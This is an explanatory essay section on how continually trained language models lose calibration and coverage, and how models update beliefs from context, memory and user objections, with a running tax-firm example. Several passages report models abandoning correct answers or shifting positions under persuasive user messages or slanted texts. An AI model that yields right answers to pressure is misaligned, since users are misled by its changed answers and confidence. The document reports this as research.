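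The essay is right that an old report guarantees nothing about new weights, but a model's weights can change without much effect on its answers, and the essay doesn't measure how quickly reports become misleading. It also acknowledged in January 2026 that learning of this kind had not reached the leading models at scale. Experiments on models trained in sequence give a better idea of how quickly reports become misleading, and they show that freezing each version doesn't protect calibration if nobody measures it again.

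### The first measurements

Li, Piccoli and colleagues published the first broad study, *Calibration of Continual Learning Models*, in 2024. They trained networks to recognize images and to choose moves in Atari games, one group of tasks after another. On a set of pictures in 100 categories, a network trained on all the categories at once was right 64% of the time and had a binned calibration error of 15 percentage points. A network trained on ten categories at a time, with no protection against forgetting, forgot the earlier categories but still assigned high confidence to its answers. It was right 8% of the time and had a calibration error of 72 points.

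A common protection is experience replay, which mixes stored examples from old tasks into the new training. On the Atari games, replay raised accuracy from 21% to 29%, but calibration error also rose, from 35 to 49 points.

Li and colleagues instead store some examples without training on them and, after each task, fit a correction such as temperature scaling on old and new examples together. With replay on the Atari games, this reduced the error of one correction method from 41 to 13 points. But accuracy sometimes fell sharply. On the 100 categories, replay alone was right 40% of the time, compared with 23% when temperature scaling was added and 15% when the temperature was fitted on old and new examples. The temperature stayed in place while the network trained on the next task, so it affected what the network learned. In a finished network, a temperature can't change which answer ranks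 highest.

### Coverage falls before accuracy

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, ran the main experiment on language models. They used five models from the Pythia, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with between 410 million and 8 billion parameters, and put each through eight sequences of tasks:

- two rotations through standard language tests, such as judging whether a film review is positive
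- a move from general questions to legal ones, another to medical ones, and another to writing code
- exam questions of increasing difficulty
- news articles on changing topics
- a mixture of several of these changes

For each task they trained a LoRA addition on 10,000 examples. They also set a cutoff for the model's prediction sets, the lists of possible answers from the last section. A list included every answer whose token probability met the cutoff, which was chosen so that 90% of the lists would contain the right answer. They kept the old cutoff while training continued, and after each step measured accuracy, calibration error and coverage on the tasks so far.

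In the most striking case, the coverage of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.92 to 0.61 over five tasks, while its accuracy stayed within three points of where it started, so a firm that monitored only accuracy would have seen almost no sign of the decline. Shihab and colleagues report that coverage loss averaged about 3.4 times accuracy loss across the seven sequences other than coding. The average losses they list, 20.6 points for coverage and 5.4 for accuracy, give a ratio of 3.8, so the figure depends on how the average is taken. The 8-billion-parameter model lost the most coverage, 24.6 points on average, and the least accuracy, 4.0 points.

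The run described in most detail is less convincing. After a Pythia model was trained on film reviews, its coverage on an unrelated test fell from 0.87 to 0.34, while its accuracy changed by only two points. But that test has three possible answers, and the model started at 30% accuracy, about the same as blind guessing, so it had no accuracy to lose. The Llama result doesn't rest on this run, but all five models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the ratio may be different for the leading systems.

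### Why accuracy can survive when calibration doesn't

Accuracy depends only on which answer the model gives the highest probability, while calibration and coverage also depend on how much probability it gives each answer.

Suppose the tax system answers 100 yes-or-no questions. On 80 of them it gives its top answer a probability of 0.9, and 72 of those answers are right. On the other 20 it gives its top answer 0.6, and 12 are right. Its accuracy is 84% and its calibration error is zero. With a cutoff of 0.3, the list contains only the top answer for the 80 easier questions and both answers for the 20 harder ones. It includes the right answer for 72 + 20 = 92 of the 100 questions, so coverage is 92%.

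Now suppose that an update cubes the odds of every preferred answer. The 0.9 becomes 0.999 and the 0.6 becomes 0.77, but each question keeps the same preferred answer, so accuracy is still 84%. The less likely answer on the harder questions now has a probability of 0.23, which is below the cutoff, so it is no longer listed. Coverage falls to 84%, and the calibration error rises from zero to about 0.11. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2 would restore coverage to 92% without further training.

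Methods for reducing forgetting are meant to keep the correct answer the most probable one, but they can also make the probabilities more extreme. Experience replay trains the network repeatedly on the same stored examples. If the network has memorized 500 of them, it can lower its training penalty on those examples further only by moving the probabilities of the correct answers closer to 1, even though it may still be right on only 84% of new questions. The logarithmic penalty used in training is a proper scoring rule, but it rewards calibration on the training examples, where the network makes hardly any mistakes.

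Shihab and colleagues tested ten standard settings of such methods on the mixed sequence with the 8-billion-parameter model. Plain training reduced accuracy by 8.3 points and coverage by 33.1. Replaying 5% of the old data cut the accuracy loss to 1.7 points, but coverage still fell by 22.8. With the other nine settings, coverage fell by between 22.9 and 30.2 points.

They also compared two explanations for the loss of coverage in the Pythia run. Changes in accuracy explained only 18% of the variation in coverage, while shifts in the distribution of the probabilities given to right answers explained 89%. A high figure is to be expected for the second explanation, because a change in coverage is itself a shift in that distribution, measured at the cutoff. The 18% is more informative. It suggests that forgetting alone doesn't explain the lost coverage, though accuracy on many of the tasks in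 this run was too low to fall much.

Accuracy and calibration often improve together. *IDER* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong positive correlation between them in continual learning. Replay greatly improved both in Li and colleagues' picture experiment, but their Atari result is an exception. A firm therefore can't rely on the correlation to tell whether its latest update was another exception.

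### A buffer of 200 examples

As a remedy, Shihab and colleagues propose calibration replay, in which the developer sets aside 200 questions with known answers for each task and never trains on them. After every update, the developer runs the new model on each task's 200 questions and sets a new cutoff for that task. For 90% coverage, the developer ranks the 200 right answers from most to least probable and uses the probability of the 181st as the cutoff.

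The guarantee follows from ranking the right answer to a new question together with the 200 stored right answers. If the new question is like the stored ones, its right answer is equally likely to have any of the 201 ranks. The chance that it is among the top 181, and therefore on the list, is at least 181/201, or just over 90%. This is an average over possible buffers. With one particular buffer of 200, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about two points.

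Calibration replay reduced the average coverage loss in the seven sequences from 20.6 points to about 1.5. Accuracy didn't change, because the method leaves the model alone. On the mixed sequence with the 8-billion-parameter model, where the old cutoff lost 33.1 points, the alternatives did less well:

| Repair after each update | Coverage loss in points |
|---|---|
| New cutoff for each task, 200 examples per task | 1.8 |
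| One new cutoff for all tasks together | 5.6 |
| New temperature for each task | 11.4 |
| One new cutoff from the latest task only | 12.8 |

One cutoff for all tasks guarantees only average coverage, so coverage on a single task can still be poor. Smaller buffers also work, but less precisely. The loss was 4.8 points with 50 examples per task and 0.6 with 1,000.

Reusing the questions is the main benefit for the tax firm. Accountants could check only about ten new answers from each five-hour version, but every version could answer the same 200 stored questions before release, so the firm could measure each version's calibration. However, the firm must keep the stored questions out of training and can't use them to choose the best of many candidate versions. The proof no longer applies to a version chosen that way, which may have been lucky on those 200 questions.

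The repair restores coverage by making the lists longer. It doesn't recover anything the model has forgotten or change the model's stated confidence. The proof covers questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and Shihab and colleagues call their results on writing code exploratory. For code, they counted a success when at least one program on the list passed its tests, which is only a rough substitute for coverage. They studied only training on labeled examples, not continued training on raw text.

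### When the mix of questions is unknown

Calibration replay requires the firm to know which task each question belongs to. Earlier work had dealt with the more basic problem that a model trained in sequence has little access to old data. Gao and Liu (2025), in *Model Uncertainty Quantification by Conformal Prediction in Continual Learning*, proved that the coverage of their prediction sets approaches the chosen level as data accumulate, and connected the length of prediction intervals with forgetting. Their guarantee holds in the limit, whereas the guarantee for calibration replay holds for any buffer size.

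Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*, studied written answers to questions from an unknown mix of subjects. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on one subject after another, and used agreement among sampled answers to measure confidence. They fitted a single cutoff to the final model, using equal numbers of stored questions from every subject. Coverage was too high when most new questions came from an easy subject and too low when most came from a hard one.

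Their method estimates the mix and then weights the stored examples to match. A program sorts new questions by subject, and its error rates are measured on the stored examples. Suppose it correctly labels 90% of home-office questions but also labels 20% of travel questions as home-office. If it labels 550 of 1,000 new questions as home-office, and h is the true number, then 0.9h + 0.2(1,000 − h) = 550, so h is 500. In the main experiments, such estimates were off by 1% to 11%, and coverage came close to the target.

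As with a single cutoff for all tasks, the guarantee holds only for the mix as a whole. The lists can also be long. On a balanced mix of trivia questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed about three answers per list for 90% coverage and eight for 95%. No cutoff can put the right answer on the list if the model never samples it, so Zhou and Cheng let the model decline some questions.

They decide when to decline by measuring how scattered the sampled answers are. The measure is the entropy of the groups of answers divided by the maximum entropy for that number of groups, so more scattered answers can get a lower score. For example, twenty samples split 18 to 2 score 0.47, but a split of 18, 1 and 1 scores only 0.36. The measure still produced shorter lists than a small network trained to predict which questions the model could answer.

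Zhou and Cheng also found no way to reuse the sampled answers after an update, so the new model has to answer the stored questions many times again. This takes computing time but no further work by experts, as long as the stored answers are still correct. If a new tax law makes the answers to all 200 home-office questions wrong, accountants who check 50 answers a day need four days to correct the buffer. On a five-hour cycle, the firm would release about 19 versions in that time, each with a cutoff fitted to the old law.

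## From 2022: language models that change their beliefs through context and memory

The firm in the last example needs four days to correct its stored answers after a new tax law, but it can tell the system about the law in minutes by adding it to the context, the text that the model reads before it answers. The context can also contain a customer's remarks, notes that the system saved from earlier conversations, and documents that a search program retrieves. The weights don't change, so deleting the text brings back the old answer.

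A change of belief here means a difference between a model's two answers to the same question. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the probabilities of a model's possible answers before and after text enters its context. It also compares the model's behavior before and after, measured by the action it chooses when it has tools to use. Stated beliefs and behavior can differ. For example, a model that argues for veganism may still pick a steakhouse.

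In 2022 Xie and colleagues gave a reason to expect such changes to follow Bayes' rule. Suppose that each training document comes from one of many hidden sources, each with its own patterns. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the source from the text so far, and an ideal predictor does this by conditionalization. Examples in a prompt then act as evidence about the source. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that this result assumes sources of a simple mathematical kind, among other things. The result doesn't prove that arbitrary prompts work this way in real language models.

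### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the idea with the martingale property. Their example is a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. A model could predict patient 51's result directly, or first make up the other 49 missing results and then predict it. The made-up results contain no new information, so the second prediction, averaged over many sets of them, should match the first.

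In the simplest experiment, the models were given 50 tosses of a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads and continued the sequence many times. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range that a Bayesian calculation allows, though GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Models left the range more often over 100 tosses. When the data were numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 departed clearly from the range even on a short continuation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when the data were descriptions of patients in words. As the number of observed coin tosses grew, the uncertainty of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would.

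Failures on long continuations are less informative than failures on short ones, because small errors add up. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. The test also assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, so the fixed-share learner from earlier would fail it. After a long run of right answers, that learner forecasts an 11% chance of error on the next answer but about 17% on an answer 50 places later, because the error rate may have switched by then. These forecasts are coherent, so failing the test is a fault when the data come from coin flips or randomized trials, but not always when the world is changing.

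Newer models do much better if they can reason in writing before they answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested coherence with bets. If exactly one of two outcomes will happen, someone who gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 will pay $1.10 for two tickets that together return $1. The paper tested updating in fictional worlds of protein classes, generated so that no model could have read the answers in training. It compared the models' probabilities with the true posterior. Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the exact posterior when a formula existed and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. With code, they also came close when no formula existed.

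The 2024 finding therefore still describes models that answer immediately, but it does not describe the best that current models can do. But the experimenters supplied the prior in these tests. A customer who writes "my neighbor was allowed to claim this" supplies neither a prior nor the probability of hearing this if it were false.

### Reasoning that confirms its starting point

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked at open-ended questions, where nobody can calculate the right posterior. They fitted a straight line to the changes in belief during reasoning:

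change in belief = M × starting belief + constant.

The score M is zero if changes in belief are unpredictable, as the martingale property requires. If M is 0.1, a claim that starts at 0.8 gains 0.04 more on average than one that starts at 0.4.

Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reasoned about forecasting questions, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o then rated the belief expressed at each step, and its ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 setups. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference overall. But when two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, 12 of 18 scores were negative, and none differed significantly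 from zero.

He and colleagues call the positive scores belief entrenchment, but a positive score can also come from good reasoning. Suppose a model starts too cautiously, giving a probability of 0.6 to claims that are true 80% of the time and 0.4 to claims that are true 20% of the time. If reasoning moves these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the model becomes calibrated, but its score is positive because its beliefs moved in the direction they already leaned.

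Accuracy can separate the two cases. In forecasting, setups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. The step-by-step forecasts, which scored 0.04, were on average worse than always saying 50%. This supports the claim that the forecasts were entrenched. The study didn't establish such a link for papers, and opinions have no answer key, so the highest scores are the hardest to interpret.

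### Beliefs that shift with the reading

Text written by others can change a model's stated beliefs much more than its own reasoning does. Geng and colleagues found that GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after debating moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model, and Claude 4 Sonnet did so in 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade it with facts, the figure for GPT-5 rose to 72.7%. Reading alone had a smaller effect. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions after reading long political texts, and 10.8% after doing its own web research.

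The models also changed their actions after the debates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its choice of action in 40% of cases, far more often than it changed its stated position. GPT-5 changed its actions less often than its stated position.

A shift is not an error in itself, because most of these questions have no agreed answer and a good argument ought to change minds. More worryingly, when Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each political question, Grok 4 still shifted on 83% to 90% of the questions after reading conservative texts. If the shifts came from evidence on the question, removing that evidence should have reduced them. Some evidence may have remained, since the sentences were chosen by similarity of meaning, which is only a rough guide to relevance. But the general slant of a text probably affects the model's answers as well.

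### Calibration at turn T

With factual questions, researchers can check whether a model's confidence still matches its accuracy after a user objects. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced a measure for this, called ECE@T, in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*. It is the usual binned calibration error, computed only on the answers that a model gave at turn T of many conversations.

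Suppose the tax system answers with a confidence of 0.8 in each of 100 conversations, and 90 of the answers are right. The customers object, the system answers again with a confidence of 0.8, and 70 are right. ECE@1 and ECE@2 are both 0.1, but the error for all 200 answers together is zero, as it was for the forecaster who said 50% for two years.

Zhang, Li and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions from three standard datasets and replied to its first answer with a persuasive message. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer. On trivia questions, the calibration error rose from 6.4 points at the first turn to 26.4 at the second, and on the other two datasets it rose by 14 and 10 points. The model switched from right answers to wrong ones much more often than from wrong to right.

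Its confidence also often moved in the wrong direction. In 23.7% of the conversations where confidence rose, the answer had changed from right to wrong. This can happen because token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, and a phrase is easier to predict once it has appeared in the conversation.

The paper's proposed fix is MTCal, a small network that reads the model's internal state and outputs a confidence. It is trained to predict the accuracy of similar answers at the same turn. At the second turn, MTCal cut the error from 26.4 points to 2.3 on trivia questions, from 21.6 to 6.4 on science questions, and from 35.0 to 6.1 on questions from web searches. A version trained on all turns pooled together still had an error of 21.3 points at the second turn on trivia, so most of the improvement on trivia came from separating the turns.

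MTCal restores calibration but doesn't bring back the right answers the model gave up. The Brier score for whole trivia conversations improved only from 0.222 to 0.200. In a separate step, Zhang, Li and colleagues used the confidence to influence which words the model chose, which kept accuracy fairly stable under persuasion. The calibrator needs access to the model's internal state, which companies that sell closed models don't provide. The test conversations also ended once the model had changed its mind, so they don't show how well MTCal follows a model that changes its mind repeatedly.

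A model's confidence can also be miscalibrated when the user gives it true information. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, gave models a series of true hints, for example about a secret city. In the city game, the stated confidence of Llama 3.1 8B differed from its accuracy by 75 points on average and tended to fall slightly as the hints accumulated. They proposed instead asking the model whether the hints rule out every other answer. This reduced the gap to 35 points, and confidence usually rose with each hint.

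But that is different from whether the answer is right. If the hints leave two equally likely cities, they don't determine the answer, but a guess still has a 50% chance of being correct. For this model, agreement among repeated answers was better calibrated on three of the four sets of questions.

### Four signals from one conversation

These studies mostly treat each signal as an estimate of the same underlying confidence. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, checked this by taking four signals from the same conversations: the confidence the model states, the probability of its tokens, P(True), and a probe. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true. The probe is a simple formula that predicts from the model's internal state whether an answer is right. Tran fitted it to first answers and then left it unchanged.

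The table gives the average changes for the model Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions after the user's second message.

| Second message | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Token probability | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | −0.03 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | −0.15 | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and names the right answer | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

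A calibration result depends on how confidence is measured. When the user pushed a wrong answer, the calibration error rose from 0.23 to 0.41 for token probabilities, stayed near 0.2 for P(True), and fell from 0.50 to 0.38 for stated confidence. The fall is hardly an improvement, because the model's stated confidence was well below its accuracy. It averaged 0.28 when the model was right 59% of the time, and 0.10 when the model was right 44% of the time.

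The answers themselves changed mainly when the user suggested an answer. Asking the question again corrected none of the wrong answers, while an objection that gave the right answer corrected 65. An objection that gave no answer corrected 12 and made 71 right answers wrong.

Retrieved documents had a similar effect. Tran gave four models a retrieved sentence on questions they still got wrong when asked again. The models corrected 67% to 76% of these errors when the sentence contained the right answer, but at most 12% when it didn't. On questions the models had been getting right, sentences without the answer lowered accuracy from 100% to between 30% and 78%. A firm that adds loosely related tax guidance to a model's context could thus make good answers worse.

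All the models in this study are small by current standards. The exact pattern in the table is specific to Qwen2.5-7B. The signals also disagreed in the other models, but in different ways.

### The same evidence in two forms

A system that stores notes usually keeps a summary of past conversations instead of the full text. A Bayesian who assumes a fixed error rate learns exactly as much from "16 errors in 64 answers" as from the list of 64 results. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether language models also treat the two alike. They gave nine models (8 billion to 397 billion parameters) either a full record or a summary of coin tosses, then added new tosses. They used how far the estimate moved to calculate the weight of the old belief, expressed as an equivalent number of new observations.

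The weight should have been 64. Across the nine models, it was between 20 and 53 for the record and between 9 and 151 for the summary, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Systems that weight a note differently can give the same estimate until new evidence arrives. Suppose the tax system's note reports 16 errors in 64 answers, and 12 of the next 16 answers are wrong. With the uniform prior, the estimated error rate should rise to 35%. If the note counts as only 9 observations, the estimate rises to 56%, and if it counts as 151, the estimate rises only to 30%.

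The form of the question also mattered. In Llama 3.1 8B, a record of 64 tosses strongly affected which outcome the model predicted when it continued the sequence, but hardly affected its estimate of the number of heads in the next 100 tosses. A stated rate strongly affected the estimate but hardly affected the continuation. Most of this discrepancy disappeared when the model first wrote the counts into the context in a reasoning step. It then gave the 64 tosses about as much weight as 58 to 67 tosses should have, whichever form the question took.

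### A written list of beliefs

If models recover the strength of a belief from the text in their context, an agent can preserve that strength by writing it down. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that does this while repeatedly editing the program around a frozen model, such as its tools and memory, to raise its score on a set of tasks. The agent keeps a document of beliefs about how edits affect results on the tasks. Each entry contains a claim, the conditions under which it applies, a confidence between 0 and 1, the evidence for and against it, and roughly how many failures it explains.

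Before each test, the agent writes down a prediction. Afterwards it compares the prediction with the outcome and adds, revises, merges or removes entries in its list. Adding an entry is a kind of expansion, and removing one is a kind of contraction. Revising an entry can combine the two, while merging entries mainly tidies the list.

In one run, the agent predicted that answering from a summary of the evidence would help on tasks with long histories. This fixed five tasks but broke four by replacing correct answers. The agent then limited the summary to cases where the main answer was missing. Five more tasks passed, none broke, and the pass rate rose from 45% to 57.5%.

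Chen and colleagues compared the method with an otherwise identical agent without the document. On new tasks from five benchmarks, the programs built with the document always did better. The gain ranged from 2.2 points on command-line tasks to 15.2 points on GAIA, a test of research with tools, where the pass rate rose from 34.3% to 49.5%. Each comparison used only one run per method.

Whether the document's structure matters is less certain. In three short runs per method on a memory benchmark, the average training pass rate was 46.7% with the list of beliefs, 42.7% with free-form notes and 43.0% with neither. However, runs of the same method differed by up to 13 points. In another test, a model that hadn't designed the edits predicted which ones would help. It found 54% of the improvements with the document, 46% with a falsified copy and 44% without either. The three conditions ranked in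 the same order in all four runs, but four runs are too few to rule out luck.

Despite the method's name, nobody has calibrated the confidences in the list. One entry has a confidence of 0.96 although it explains only about one failure. The method also assumes that the tasks respond the same way throughout a run, so it can't detect a change or discount old evidence. A tax firm would need to add both abilities. If every entry listed the dates of its evidence, the firm could at least find the beliefs based on cases from before a new law.

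### One credence or several

Tran is right that signals which respond to different things can't all estimate one underlying confidence, but one of them still might. P(True) is the best candidate in Tran's data. When the user pushed a wrong answer, P(True) ranked right answers above wrong ones as well afterwards as before, with scores of 0.86 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. The score for token probability fell from 0.85 to 0.63. MTCal's success also suggests that the internal state contains a usable confidence that ordinary methods read badly.

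MTCal is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it learned from outcomes. A network can learn to predict errors from anything that accompanies them, such as the topic or signs that the user objects, whether or not the model has a credence. If the model stored one credence in a fixed form, a probe fitted to first answers should also work on second answers. Tran's probe scored 0.85 at ranking first answers but only 0.65 at ranking second answers.

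*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that while a Gemma model read scripted conversations, some of them role-play, the internal pattern that had marked factual answers reversed for questions about the conversation's subject. The pattern stayed roughly stable for general questions. The model may have been following what a character would call true, which the probe can't distinguish from a change of belief.

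The results of Li, Wu and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile with the view that a model has a single credence that is just measured badly. Five of the six models they studied most closely responded differently to the same new tosses depending on whether they had been given a record or a summary of the earlier tosses, although both had led to the same estimate. Measuring the current estimate better can't remove that difference.

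The evidence so far favors the view that when a model answers without reasoning first, it has no single credence, only credences that vary with the form of the evidence. A model that first writes out the counts or runs a calculation can construct a credence that doesn't depend on that form. This credence can still be wrong, because the models' answers followed the written count even when it was incorrect.

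The firm can act without settling the question, because its accountants need only the number they use to decide which answers to review. The firm has to calibrate that number against outcomes, separately for first answers and for answers given after a customer has objected. If it later replaces full transcripts with summaries, it has to calibrate again.
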